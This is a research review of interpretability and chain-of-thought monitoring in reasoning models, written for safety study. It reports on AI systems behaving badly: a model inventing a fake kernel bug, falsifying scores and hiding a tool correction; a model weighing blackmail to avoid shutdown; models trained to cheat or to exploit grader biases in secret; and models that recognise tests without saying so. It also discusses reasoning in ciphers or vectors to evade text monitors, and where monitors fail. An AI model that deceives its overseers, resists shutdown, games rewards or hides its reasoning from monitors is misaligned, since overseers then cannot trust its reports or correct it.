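Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data, fine-tuning two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops out of about 40,000. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and 3% in the other. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1%. These results do not settle what the probe measures, because examples that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway would be good training material on either interpretation.

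### Refusal with and without reasoning

Restricting a comparison to harmful requests avoids mixing harm with refusal. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, made this comparison in Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. In four Qwen3 models, GPT-4.1 judged 14 to 23% of responses to harmful requests to be harmful when the models reasoned first, and 7 to 15% when they did not.

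For each layer, the researchers calculated one difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests, and another between harmful requests that the model refused and those it fulfilled. The first, the harm direction, separated harmful from harmless requests across tokens and layers in both modes, although the two groups came from different datasets and may also have differed in phrasing.

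The refusal direction worked less consistently. When the model skipped its reasoning, the scores of refused and fulfilled requests separated in later layers, particularly at the end of the user's message and in the empty block where the reasoning would have been. When the model did reason, the two groups' scores overlapped throughout the chain of thought.

In this model, the reasoning contained a clear signal of harm but no clear signal of refusal. This supports the view that Yin and colleagues' high scores during the reasoning reflect harm recognition. The evidence is indirect, because Yan and colleagues studied a different model and averaged their scores over many reasoning tokens. The reasoning probably does contain some information about refusal, since Chan and colleagues' probes, which were also applied only to harmful requests, predicted much better than chance whether the answer would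 be safe.

Yan and colleagues also searched for attention heads that support refusal by examining where each head attended when the model produced its first token in response to a harmful request. When the model skipped its reasoning, head 16 in layer 10 attended mainly to the empty reasoning block. When the model was about to reason, the same head attended to the word "assistant", which marks the start of the model's turn. Other heads behaved similarly, and the most influential were in the lower layers.

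The researchers interpret this change as a way for the model to limit its rationalising and refuse. But the head's attention had to change whatever the head does, because there is no empty block to attend to when the model reasons. Stronger evidence comes from disabling these heads, which weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random ones. Yan and colleagues ran that test with reasoning switched off, so it does not show that the same heads control refusal after a long chain of thought.

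### Unsafe narratives before a refusal

The reasoning before a refusal can still be unsafe. Hu and colleagues describe two studies in which the reasoning was safe less often than the final answer. For example, a model asked for a false news report about a poisoned water supply might invent a headline and a quotation from a health official while it reasons, and then decline to write the report. A person who read only the reply would not see the invented material in the chain of thought.

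*CoT is Not the Chain of Truth* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies this problem in fake news generation. Tong and colleagues mainly found that the chain of thought can contain and develop unsafe narratives even when the model rejects the request. They also found that the risk rises significantly when models use their thinking mode. Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied the reverse case, where safe-looking reasoning came before a harmful answer.

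The researchers analysed the chain of thought layer by layer and evaluated individual attention heads using spectral measures of each head's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the head's input to changes in its output. Spectral measures summarise how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. For example, a matrix might triple a change in one direction and shrink a change in another to a tenth of its size. Unlike the Jacobian lens, these measures do not decode activations into words.

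Tong and colleagues use three measures, called stability, geometry and energy, to quantify how particular attention heads respond to deceptive reasoning patterns or embed them. In several reasoning models, the critical decisions about routing, or how attention heads move information through the model, were concentrated in a few consecutive middle layers.

A head's sensitivity does not directly show what information it moves. As with the word "poison" before a refusal, a head's strong reaction to a false story could help the model write the story or recognise it as false. The middle layers would be linked specifically to unsafe reasoning only if they stood out less when the model wrote about true news.

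The finding also differs from evidence of hidden intentions. If the unsafe narrative appears in the written chain of thought, a text monitor can find it without access to the layers. Layer-by-layer analysis could still help explain how the narrative arises and where a developer might intervene, even if it adds little to detection.

### Comparing the layers

The studies name almost every part of the model as important for safety. The table lists what each one measured and where.

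| Study | What it measured | Position in the text | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | separation of harmful and harmless prompts | last prompt token | from layer 1, strong at 50–70% |
| Mohammad | projection onto a harm direction | last prompt token | rises steadily with depth |
| Yang and colleagues | ranks of refusal and affirmative words | first reasoning token | change in deep layers |
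| Yin and colleagues | drop in refusal score and heads that cause it | end of the reasoning | mostly deep layers |
| Yan and colleagues | heads that support refusal | first token of the response | mostly lower layers |
| Tong and colleagues | routing by attention heads | chain of thought | a few adjacent middle layers |

Most of these results are compatible. Harm can be detectable in early layers even though the next word becomes clear only in late ones. A single model could contain both the lower-layer heads that Yan and colleagues found and the deeper ones that Yin and colleagues found, since one group supports refusal and the other suppresses it. Tong and colleagues' finding about middle layers concerns how information moves during reasoning about false news, which may happen at a different depth from the recognition of a harmful prompt.

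The results for the start of the reasoning are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues report that the refusal signal collapses at the first written token, while Yin and colleagues report that scores rise gradually and then stay high for a long period. Both teams studied the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. The results may differ because the teams' directions represent different things. Yang and colleagues' directions come from heads involved in the choice between "I" and "Sure", whereas Yin and colleagues' probe learned to distinguish refused harmful requests from ordinary conversation.

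The way the teams plotted their scores may also contribute to the apparent disagreement. Yin and colleagues rescaled each text to a length of 100 to average over chains of different lengths. In a text of a thousand tokens, each point on that scale covers ten tokens, so a drop at one token could disappear. Applying both scores to the same responses, token by token, would show whether the results really disagree.

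The choice of tool also affects the depth at which changes appear. The logit lens works best near the end of a model, so a study that uses it is likely to find important changes there. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the last layer, so it would tend to give weaker readings in earlier layers, where the same information may be encoded in different directions.

The six studies do not establish a single sequence in which lower layers recognise harm, middle layers route the information and late layers choose the words. None of them followed a refusal through all of these stages, and they used different models, prompts and token positions. Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts would suit a test of this sequence, because the same request sometimes leads to refusal and sometimes to compliance. Researchers could copy activations from a chain that ends in refusal into one that ends in compliance,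 one layer and position at a time, and record where the copy changes the outcome. Since both chains answer the same request, differences in topic could not explain the result.

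## Unsafe intentions and reasoning that the text does not show

Suppose a coding agent has failed to find a bug and is about to invent one. If it writes "I'll make one up" in its chain of thought, a text monitor can catch the plan. But the agent could write the plan in encoded text that people can't read. If its design allows, it could work out the plan in vectors that never become words. Or it could write a readable account of its work that never mentions that the bug is fake.

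Researchers have used layer readouts to look for codes, vectors and omissions. For codes and vectors, they chose tasks where they already knew what a correct readout would contain. Omissions are harder to study because there is usually no independent record of what the model left out.

### Reasoning written in a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". They collected responses to ordinary prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13, left the answers in English, and fine-tuned the same model on about 85,500 of these examples.

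They tested it on 50 questions that each required two intermediate facts. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its enciphered reasoning included the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens while the model wrote in cipher. They measured how much probability the lens gave to the English translation of the word the model was writing. This probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. The model apparently still represented English words at that depth and converted them to cipher in later layers.

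To reconstruct whole chains of thought, they took the lens's top-ranked token at each position, dropped repeats, and had a small Llama model turn the fragments into readable paragraphs. A larger Llama model rated each paragraph's similarity to the deciphered original on a scale of 0 to 10. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence tokens improved the scores significantly.

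The reconstructions were less reliable on details. For a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the deciphered reasoning named only Hillary Clinton, but the lens also produced the fragment "Cond", which the paraphrasing model expanded into Condoleezza Rice. Rice was Clinton's predecessor, so the fragment could be noise or a candidate that the reasoning model represented but never wrote. In the Sally Ride example, the paraphrasing model added a birth year that appeared in neither the fragments nor the original. An analyst would therefore have to check any alarming sentence in a reconstruction against the raw fragments.

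Fang and Marks decoded the text without the cipher's key, but they used the known translations to find the best layer. An analyst facing an unknown code would need another way to choose a layer, such as looking for the one that decodes to the most coherent English.

ROT-13 is an easy test because it changes only the spelling of words, not their meaning or order. The model also learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning, through fine-tuning that makes limited changes to the weights. It could therefore keep most of its existing processing and add a conversion step near the end. The fine-tuning also didn't change the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens relies on.

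Fang and Marks warn that a code which emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly. They cite a report by the evaluation organisation METR that GPT-5 used words such as "marinade" in its reasoning, and that it was unclear why. Replacing letters would not reveal what such a word meant.

Current models may reason poorly in harder ciphers. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to 10 models on each of 28 ciphers and found that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when a model reasons in cipher. Guo reports that reasoning in cipher gave better results than answering immediately only when the cipher was very simple. Models gained nothing from reasoning in moderately difficult ciphers, even ones they could translate into English. But people chose these ciphers, and Guo notes that the experiments do not rule out encodings that suit language models better.

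### Reasoning in vectors

A latent reasoning model can reason without writing its intermediate steps. It feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input, repeats this a set number of times, and then writes an answer. Most of the interpretability work covers two designs, Coconut and CODI, which both learn from examples of written reasoning. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with vectors. CODI trains one model to reason both in text and in vectors, and to have similar activations in both modes just before the answer.

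The logit lens works surprisingly well on small latent reasoning models. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a model that uses six vectors to solve three-step maths problems. The model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth vectors, where the logit lens could decode them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested both designs on a larger scale, using versions of GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The lens ranked 30 first at one vector, 40 first at a later one and 70 first at the last, matching the expected calculation.

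They automated this check by searching the top ten tokens at each vector for the numbers in a known solution, in a workable order. They found a complete solution for up to 65 to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. They counted a match to any of several valid solutions, typically five per problem, so some matches could be accidental.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used a second method that did not need a known solution. They proposed steps from the decoded numbers, then changed the prompt to see whether the numbers changed as expected. For example, if the prompt now said the person had solved four crosswords, the 30 should become 40. They could verify a chain of steps this way for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

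On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without using any vectors. Earlier researchers had proposed that the vectors let the models search many paths at once. If the answer doesn't depend on the vectors, decoding them can't explain how the model reached it.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for the limits of this approach. They trained a three-layer CODI model on a calculation in which each step needs the previous result:

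s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

Here x(t) is the next input, and "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the calculation starts at 3, then gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16.

On problems of this length, the logit lens gave the intermediate value (13 in the example) an average probability of 36 to 71% at each of the six vectors. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and copied in activations from the correct run. This restored about 80% of the lost accuracy at the first vector and about 70% at the second. It restored none at later vectors, although the value was still readable there.

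With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the model not needing to retain the earlier ones. In arithmetic modulo 50, multiplying by 10 reduces 50 possible values to 5, so most differences between earlier results disappear. About 59% of the possible inputs share a factor with 50 and therefore cause some loss of this kind.

With a prime modulus such as 41, no step loses information, so the model has to keep track of everything. In this setting, its accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate values became unreadable. Because the model was often failing to solve the problem, the unreadable values are not evidence that it was reasoning in a form the lens couldn't detect.

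*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that shifting the models' stored vectors along directions found by probes improved their reasoning.

The vectors may be readable only because these models learned from text. When Liang and Pan removed both the written-reasoning mode and the step that aligns the two modes, the readable intermediate values disappeared. Training that rewards only correct answers would do less to make a model use vectors that decode to words. The tasks were also harmless and had exact intermediate values to look for, which a plan to deceive someone would not have.

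### Readings from Claude audits

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits in which the Jacobian lens showed words that did not appear in Claude's text. The table shows where researchers took the readings, only some of which come from text that the model wrote while working on a task.

| Model and situation | Where the reading came from | Words in the readout |
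|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, blackmail test | prompt, before any reply | "leverage", "threat", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6, invented bug | text written while working | "panic", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6, falsified scores | text and edits written while working | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6, corrected tool result | start of the tool call, then just after its output | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.6, self-approved action | message the model was writing | "fake", "fraud" |
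| Model trained to cheat at coding | start of the answer | "fake", "secretly", "trick" |
| Model trained to please its graders | start of the answer | "reward", "bias" |

In the invented-bug case, Opus 4.6 was looking for a bug in an operating system kernel. After failing to find one, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan. It then showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

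"Fake" remained in the readout while the model alternated between fabricating the bug and making another honest attempt. The text showed this alternation, so a careful reader would probably have discovered the plan too, but later. The example is better evidence that the lens can give early warning of a plan than that it can find one the text never shows.

The word "hiding" could be misread in the case of the corrected tool result. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the right one without telling the user. But "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it was not a sign that the model had already decided to conceal a correction. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

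These examples also come from sessions in which researchers already knew the model had misbehaved, so they do not show how often "fake" appears in sessions in which the model behaved honestly, for example when a programmer asks for fake data to test a program.

An experiment with comparison groups gives stronger evidence of an unspoken assessment. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more strongly than when they committed it to its preferred option or to a factual error. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

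Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an AI investigator could use the lens without a person selecting the readings. The investigator judged 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. It did worse with the lens on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 on one and 6.0 on the other, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoders. The researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work with the autoencoders, so the test measured agreement between the two tools more than accuracy.

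### The blackmail test

In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens while the model read the emails. "Leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" appeared in the readout at the messages about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared at the shutdown announcement. Just before the reply, the readout included "leverage", "murder" and "solution".

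Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as the model considering coercion. But like "poison" before a refusal, they may show only that the model had detected the opportunity. In 180 ordinary runs across six versions of the test, the model never attempted blackmail.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether suspecting a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They did this at every token, in the middle band of layers where the lens works best.

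| | Unchanged model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Blackmail attempts | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered group would be about 1 in 10,000. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, typically on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour therefore did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

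Nanda suspects that banning words such as "test" and "scenario" from the output would also have substantially reduced the statements about being tested. If so, the increase in blackmail might come from the missing statements rather than from a change in an unspoken belief.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unchanged model never attempted blackmail, even in the 29% of the 180 runs (about 52) where it did not mention a test. If leaving out the statement were enough to produce blackmail at the altered model's rate of 7%, about four of these runs should have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. However, the model might have had other reasons to behave well in these runs, so this comparison cannot replace an experiment that only bans mentioning a test.

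### Two models with trained-in misalignment

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave in a known way so they can test whether their tools detect it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two such models at the start of the models' answers to ordinary prompts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned the first model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems, and it learned to cheat. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as a coding agent.

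Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. They made each answer begin with "I" and counted how often words related to deception ranked in the lens's top ten at that token. They found essentially no such words in a version without the special training. In the misaligned model, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the credit card request, although nothing in the request suggested cheating.

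The lens may have detected what the model had been trained on rather than what it was about to do. The words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Further training on coding problems strengthened them, and safety training weakened them only partly. The signal was also weaker when the researchers averaged over the first 20 tokens the model generated. A useful test would be whether the words were stronger before the model cheated than before it answered honestly.

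Marks and colleagues trained the second model to believe that the systems grading its answers had particular biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and keep this aim secret. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without this training. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model, so an auditor using only that tool would have missed them.

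Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count, but an auditor would have to notice them among more ordinary words like "assistant" and "chat". Nanda was still very impressed that the lens could point to the hidden aim, which had taken many researchers a while to find with other methods. He also cautioned that artificial training of this kind can make a model represent a narrow topic all the time. Misalignment that arises during normal training may leave a weaker signal.

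### Predicting unspoken test awareness

Models may increasingly recognise tests without mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute that compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

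Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to build a score for test awareness. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words, averaged over the middle layers. They computed it at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. Natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 such positions as showing unspoken test awareness. The score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 85.3%.

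This again measures agreement between tools, but other checks suggest that the score tracks something related to testing. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the score on all six evaluation sets tried, and rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use lowered it on all eleven sets tried. But only 10 of 16 evaluation sets scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so a low score is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

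A more independent check uses a Qwen model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to write § when it recognised an evaluation. The lens predicted the symbol best just before the reasoning began, so its best results come from the prompt rather than the chain of thought. The table shows the AUROC at that position for four test sets.

| Test set | Anthropic's lens score | Best lens score | Best probe | Activation oracle |
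|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 67.6% | 82.1% | 79.4% | 56.2% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 54.2% | 77.7% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 51.9% | 65.7% | 51.2% | 70.2% |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 44.6% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 51.7% |
| Median | 53.1% | 71.7% | 66.1% | 63.2% |

The best lens score compares a longer list of words about evaluation with words about real use. Its median of 71.7% is probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues chose it as the best of 22 scores based on results from these same test sets. On Triggers, none of the methods did clearly better than guessing.

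Reading further into the chain of thought did not solve the problem. The probes' scores fell close to chance on WildChat and Triggers, and ranged from 37 to 65% on EvalAwareBench. Scores were higher on BBH, but its prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 97.3%, better than any method in the table.

The symbol also seems to track one kind of test awareness better than another. Its appearance had a correlation of 0.42 with the original Qwen model's remarks that it was answering a test question, but −0.09 with remarks that someone intended to evaluate it. Anthropic's score relies on the words "fictional" and "simulation", which fit a staged blackmail scenario better than an exam question. This mismatch may explain part of the score's poor result, and a model that reliably marked staged scenarios would be a fairer test of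 the score.

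## Layer-based monitors compared with monitors that read the text

When Claude Opus 4.6 invented a kernel bug, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" before the text revealed the plan, but a careful reader would probably have noticed it in the text a little later. The comparisons so far don't establish what inspecting the layers adds for a developer who already has a capable model read every chain of thought. The pooled probes that beat text judges at predicting harmful answers had labelled examples and access to the user's prompt, while the judges had neither. VERITAS was tested against small text judges that had no training examples.

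### Why reading the text works

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for text monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* because models sometimes have to write their reasoning down and often do so even when they don't have to. They have to when the reasoning takes a long enough series of dependent steps, because a transformer's limited depth means that such a series must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning of this kind. Models also learn to write from human text, so people can usually understand what they write.

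Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A text monitor can look for such statements given only a description of the misbehaviour, without labelled examples.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports the argument from necessity. A model can follow a simple hint just by repeating it, without written reasoning, and then write a justification that leaves the hint out. On harder tasks, the model needs written reasoning to work out what to do.

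If a model's text is more informative when the model needs it to reason, giving the model more unwritten computation could make the text less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this by running the layers of Ouro-2.6B four, six or eight times per token. The average monitorability score stayed between 74.1% and 74.8%. In a stress test of direct concealment, the score fell from 66.5% with four loops to 62.2% with eight. However, Ouro normally uses four loops, so the extra ones may have added little useful reasoning. Scores also varied widely between tasks. With four loops, the score was almost 100% on legal judgments but 32% on safety questions.

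Korbak and colleagues call text monitoring fragile because further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and training a model to write acceptable reasoning could make that reasoning less honest. When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

Layer readings could help most in those cases. Interpretability could in principle detect conclusions and steps that the text leaves out, but today's lenses and probes may not be able to.

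### Nine tasks chosen to be hard for text monitors

Monitors that read the text already do so well on most tests that the tests can't show whether inspecting layers helps. According to *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, having a current language model read the chain of thought is often enough for simple detection tasks. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues therefore built nine tasks, described in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, on which GPT-5.2 does poorly when it reads the text.

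Researchers compared GPT-5.2 with linear probes, attention probes and probes on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. They also included a simple classifier that uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word frequencies and gives less weight to words common across all texts.

On the seven yes-or-no tasks, a method's score is the share of positive cases it identified multiplied by the share of negative cases it identified. A method that identifies 80% of each scores 0.64. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 0. The table summarises the results on data from a different subject than the training data.

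| Question | Result on new data |
|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | every probe above 90% AUROC, GPT-5.2 worse than guessing |
| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | linear and autoencoder probes well ahead of all text methods |
| Will this reasoning make Qwen report more or less confidence than usual? | every method near chance |
| Did Qwen agree only because the user had stated a view? | probes and GPT-5.2 near chance, word frequencies declined least |
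| Did Qwen follow a professor's hint or reach the answer itself? | attention probe best |
| Is this an answer that Qwen rarely gives? | most methods barely above chance |
| Is this reasoning longer or shorter than usual for the question? | GPT-5.2 strong, attention probe about equal |

The probes succeeded most clearly at predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues cut each chain just before the model stated an answer, so every example looked as if it might be about to end. They generated 50 continuations from each point and kept only the cases where at least 45 ended soon or at least 45 continued for more than 200 tokens. Half of the test cases were positive, but when the researchers had tuned GPT-5.2 on other subjects, it answered "yes" in 93 to 100% of them.

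The probes found information that GPT-5.2 missed, but a classifier that used only word frequencies also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so at least some of that information was available in the text. The probes and the word-frequency classifier learned from 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. This training explains part of the probes' lead, and the test set of 58 examples is too small to measure the rest precisely.

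In the self-deletion task, Gemma 3 27B was repeatedly told that its answer to a puzzle was wrong, and it could use a command to shut itself down. Probes scored much higher than GPT-5.2, mainly because GPT-5.2's threshold was badly placed. Both could rank the conversations by risk, and their AUROCs were similar.

The professor task shows how much new data can change the ranking of monitors. The prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was always correct. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the probes and 0.65 for word frequencies. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.46 without examples and word frequencies to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. That test included 1,196 chains of thought but only 20 questions. In an earlier version with some wrong hints, text monitors had an AUROC above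 96%, probably because they could check whether the answer was right.

GPT-5.2 and a linear probe both scored above 0.80 at detecting agreement with the user on moral dilemmas, but they fell to chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. A much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its answer, had an AUROC of 83% on the sarcasm data. To measure it, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. A method could therefore do well at this task by detecting uncertainty rather than agreement with the user.

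A score that holds up on new data can also mislead. Word frequencies kept 98% of their score for identifying rare answers, going from 0.246 to 0.241 on new data, but both scores are at chance level.

The remaining two tasks were also difficult. One was to estimate how undecided the model was partway through its reasoning. On familiar data, the attention probe explained 42% of the variation and GPT-5.2 explained about 25%, but on new data every method typically did worse than always predicting the average. The other was to choose which sentences to keep in a summary of the reasoning, and no method performed well.

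Probes or word-frequency methods beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are better for monitoring, since the methods had far more training data. The researchers also concede that they chose tasks mostly unlike real deployments, largely because text monitors already do well on realistic ones.

A later version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers and text monitors with optimised prompts. Both often did no better than chance, and no single method was consistently best. An ensemble of all the methods, selected on familiar data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks even when tested on new data. This suggests that different methods detect different things, although reviewers who often score at chance are easy to beat.

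### The Jacobian lens against word counts

The nine-task comparison did not include the Jacobian lens. One forum user preregistered an analysis and a required margin, then tested the lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a TF-IDF classifier, which is based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the required margin, so the test did not establish that the lens was better.

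On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591. The user counted this as chance, but the interval was 0.532 to 0.659, so the lens may have been detecting something unrelated to the hidden behaviour. When the user removed the chain of thought, the lens still scored 0.620. This is one person's result on one small model, but word counts are an easy baseline to compute, and many larger studies of layer readings omit them.

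### Monitoring reasoning that was never written

A text monitor should be at its greatest disadvantage when a model reasons in vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* with versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned in text, in vectors or not at all. The vector-based versions used CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains a decoder to turn each vector into a written step.

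The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a user's suggested answer. The suggestion was always correct, and a case counted as positive if the model gave that answer with the suggestion but a different one without it. The researchers first trained the models to use such suggestions, because some versions rarely did so otherwise.

Text monitors worked well on written maths, where a model might calculate 50 but answer 60 because the user had suggested 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of positive cases, compared with 4% of the others. Such mismatches were much rarer on commonsense questions, because the model could write plausible support for the suggested answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in positive cases with reasoning from a random example, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 68% to 82%, so it had evidently relied on mismatches.

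For vector-based reasoning, the researchers used the logit lens to turn the vectors into words and trained a text monitor on those words. On maths problems similar to the training data, the monitor worked about as well as one that read written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments.

The table shows AUROC on datasets not used to train the monitors. The text monitors are language models fine-tuned for the task, and the probes read activations at the answer tokens.

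| How the model reasons | Maths: text | Maths: probe | Questions: text | Questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 87% | 90% | 67% | 88% |
| In writing | 89% | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| In vectors (CODI) | 83% | 87% | 63% | 74% |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 79% | 85% | 57% | 53% |

On maths questions, the probes beat the text monitor by 2 to 6 points. On commonsense questions, they beat it by 11 to 21 points for three of the models but did worse for SIM-CoT. The largest gap was in the model that didn't reason at all, so the probe's advantage there can't come from decoding hidden reasoning. The activations for the answer seem to carry information about how the model arrived at it.

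Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to activations matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. Their probe works only once the model is producing its answer, so it couldn't give an early warning. The model had also been trained to follow hints, and the study covers only one small base model.

### Agents that take harmful actions

A text monitor may also have trouble with an agent whose individual messages all look harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it instead. The payment may name the right company and amount but still be unsafe, because the user never authorised it. Developers often screen model inputs and outputs with guard models, separate language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied why these guards miss unsafe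 tool use.

One study used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe version, the description of the tool that the agent called lacked some information. The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe version as riskier no more often than chance, but a difference-of-means direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers instead removed information about a tool that the agent never called, the direction's accuracy fell to near chance, so it did not respond to every missing description. It might still detect incomplete descriptions of called tools rather than unsafe actions in general.

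Jiao and Anderson then built TACIT, which runs the transcript through an ordinary language model and applies a probe to the model's activations. The table compares TACIT with AgentDoG, the best guard they tested. The scores are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts) over six benchmarks.

| Monitor | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
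|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (used as released) | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 65.7% |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| Multi-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4% | 63.5% |

The probes' large lead almost disappeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the linear probe on Llama fell behind the guard. Most of the original lead came from the training data. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same examples to label transcripts in the usual way, it reached 84.2%, only 2 points below the multi-layer probe. The fine-tuned Llama model did slightly better than the multi-layer probe.

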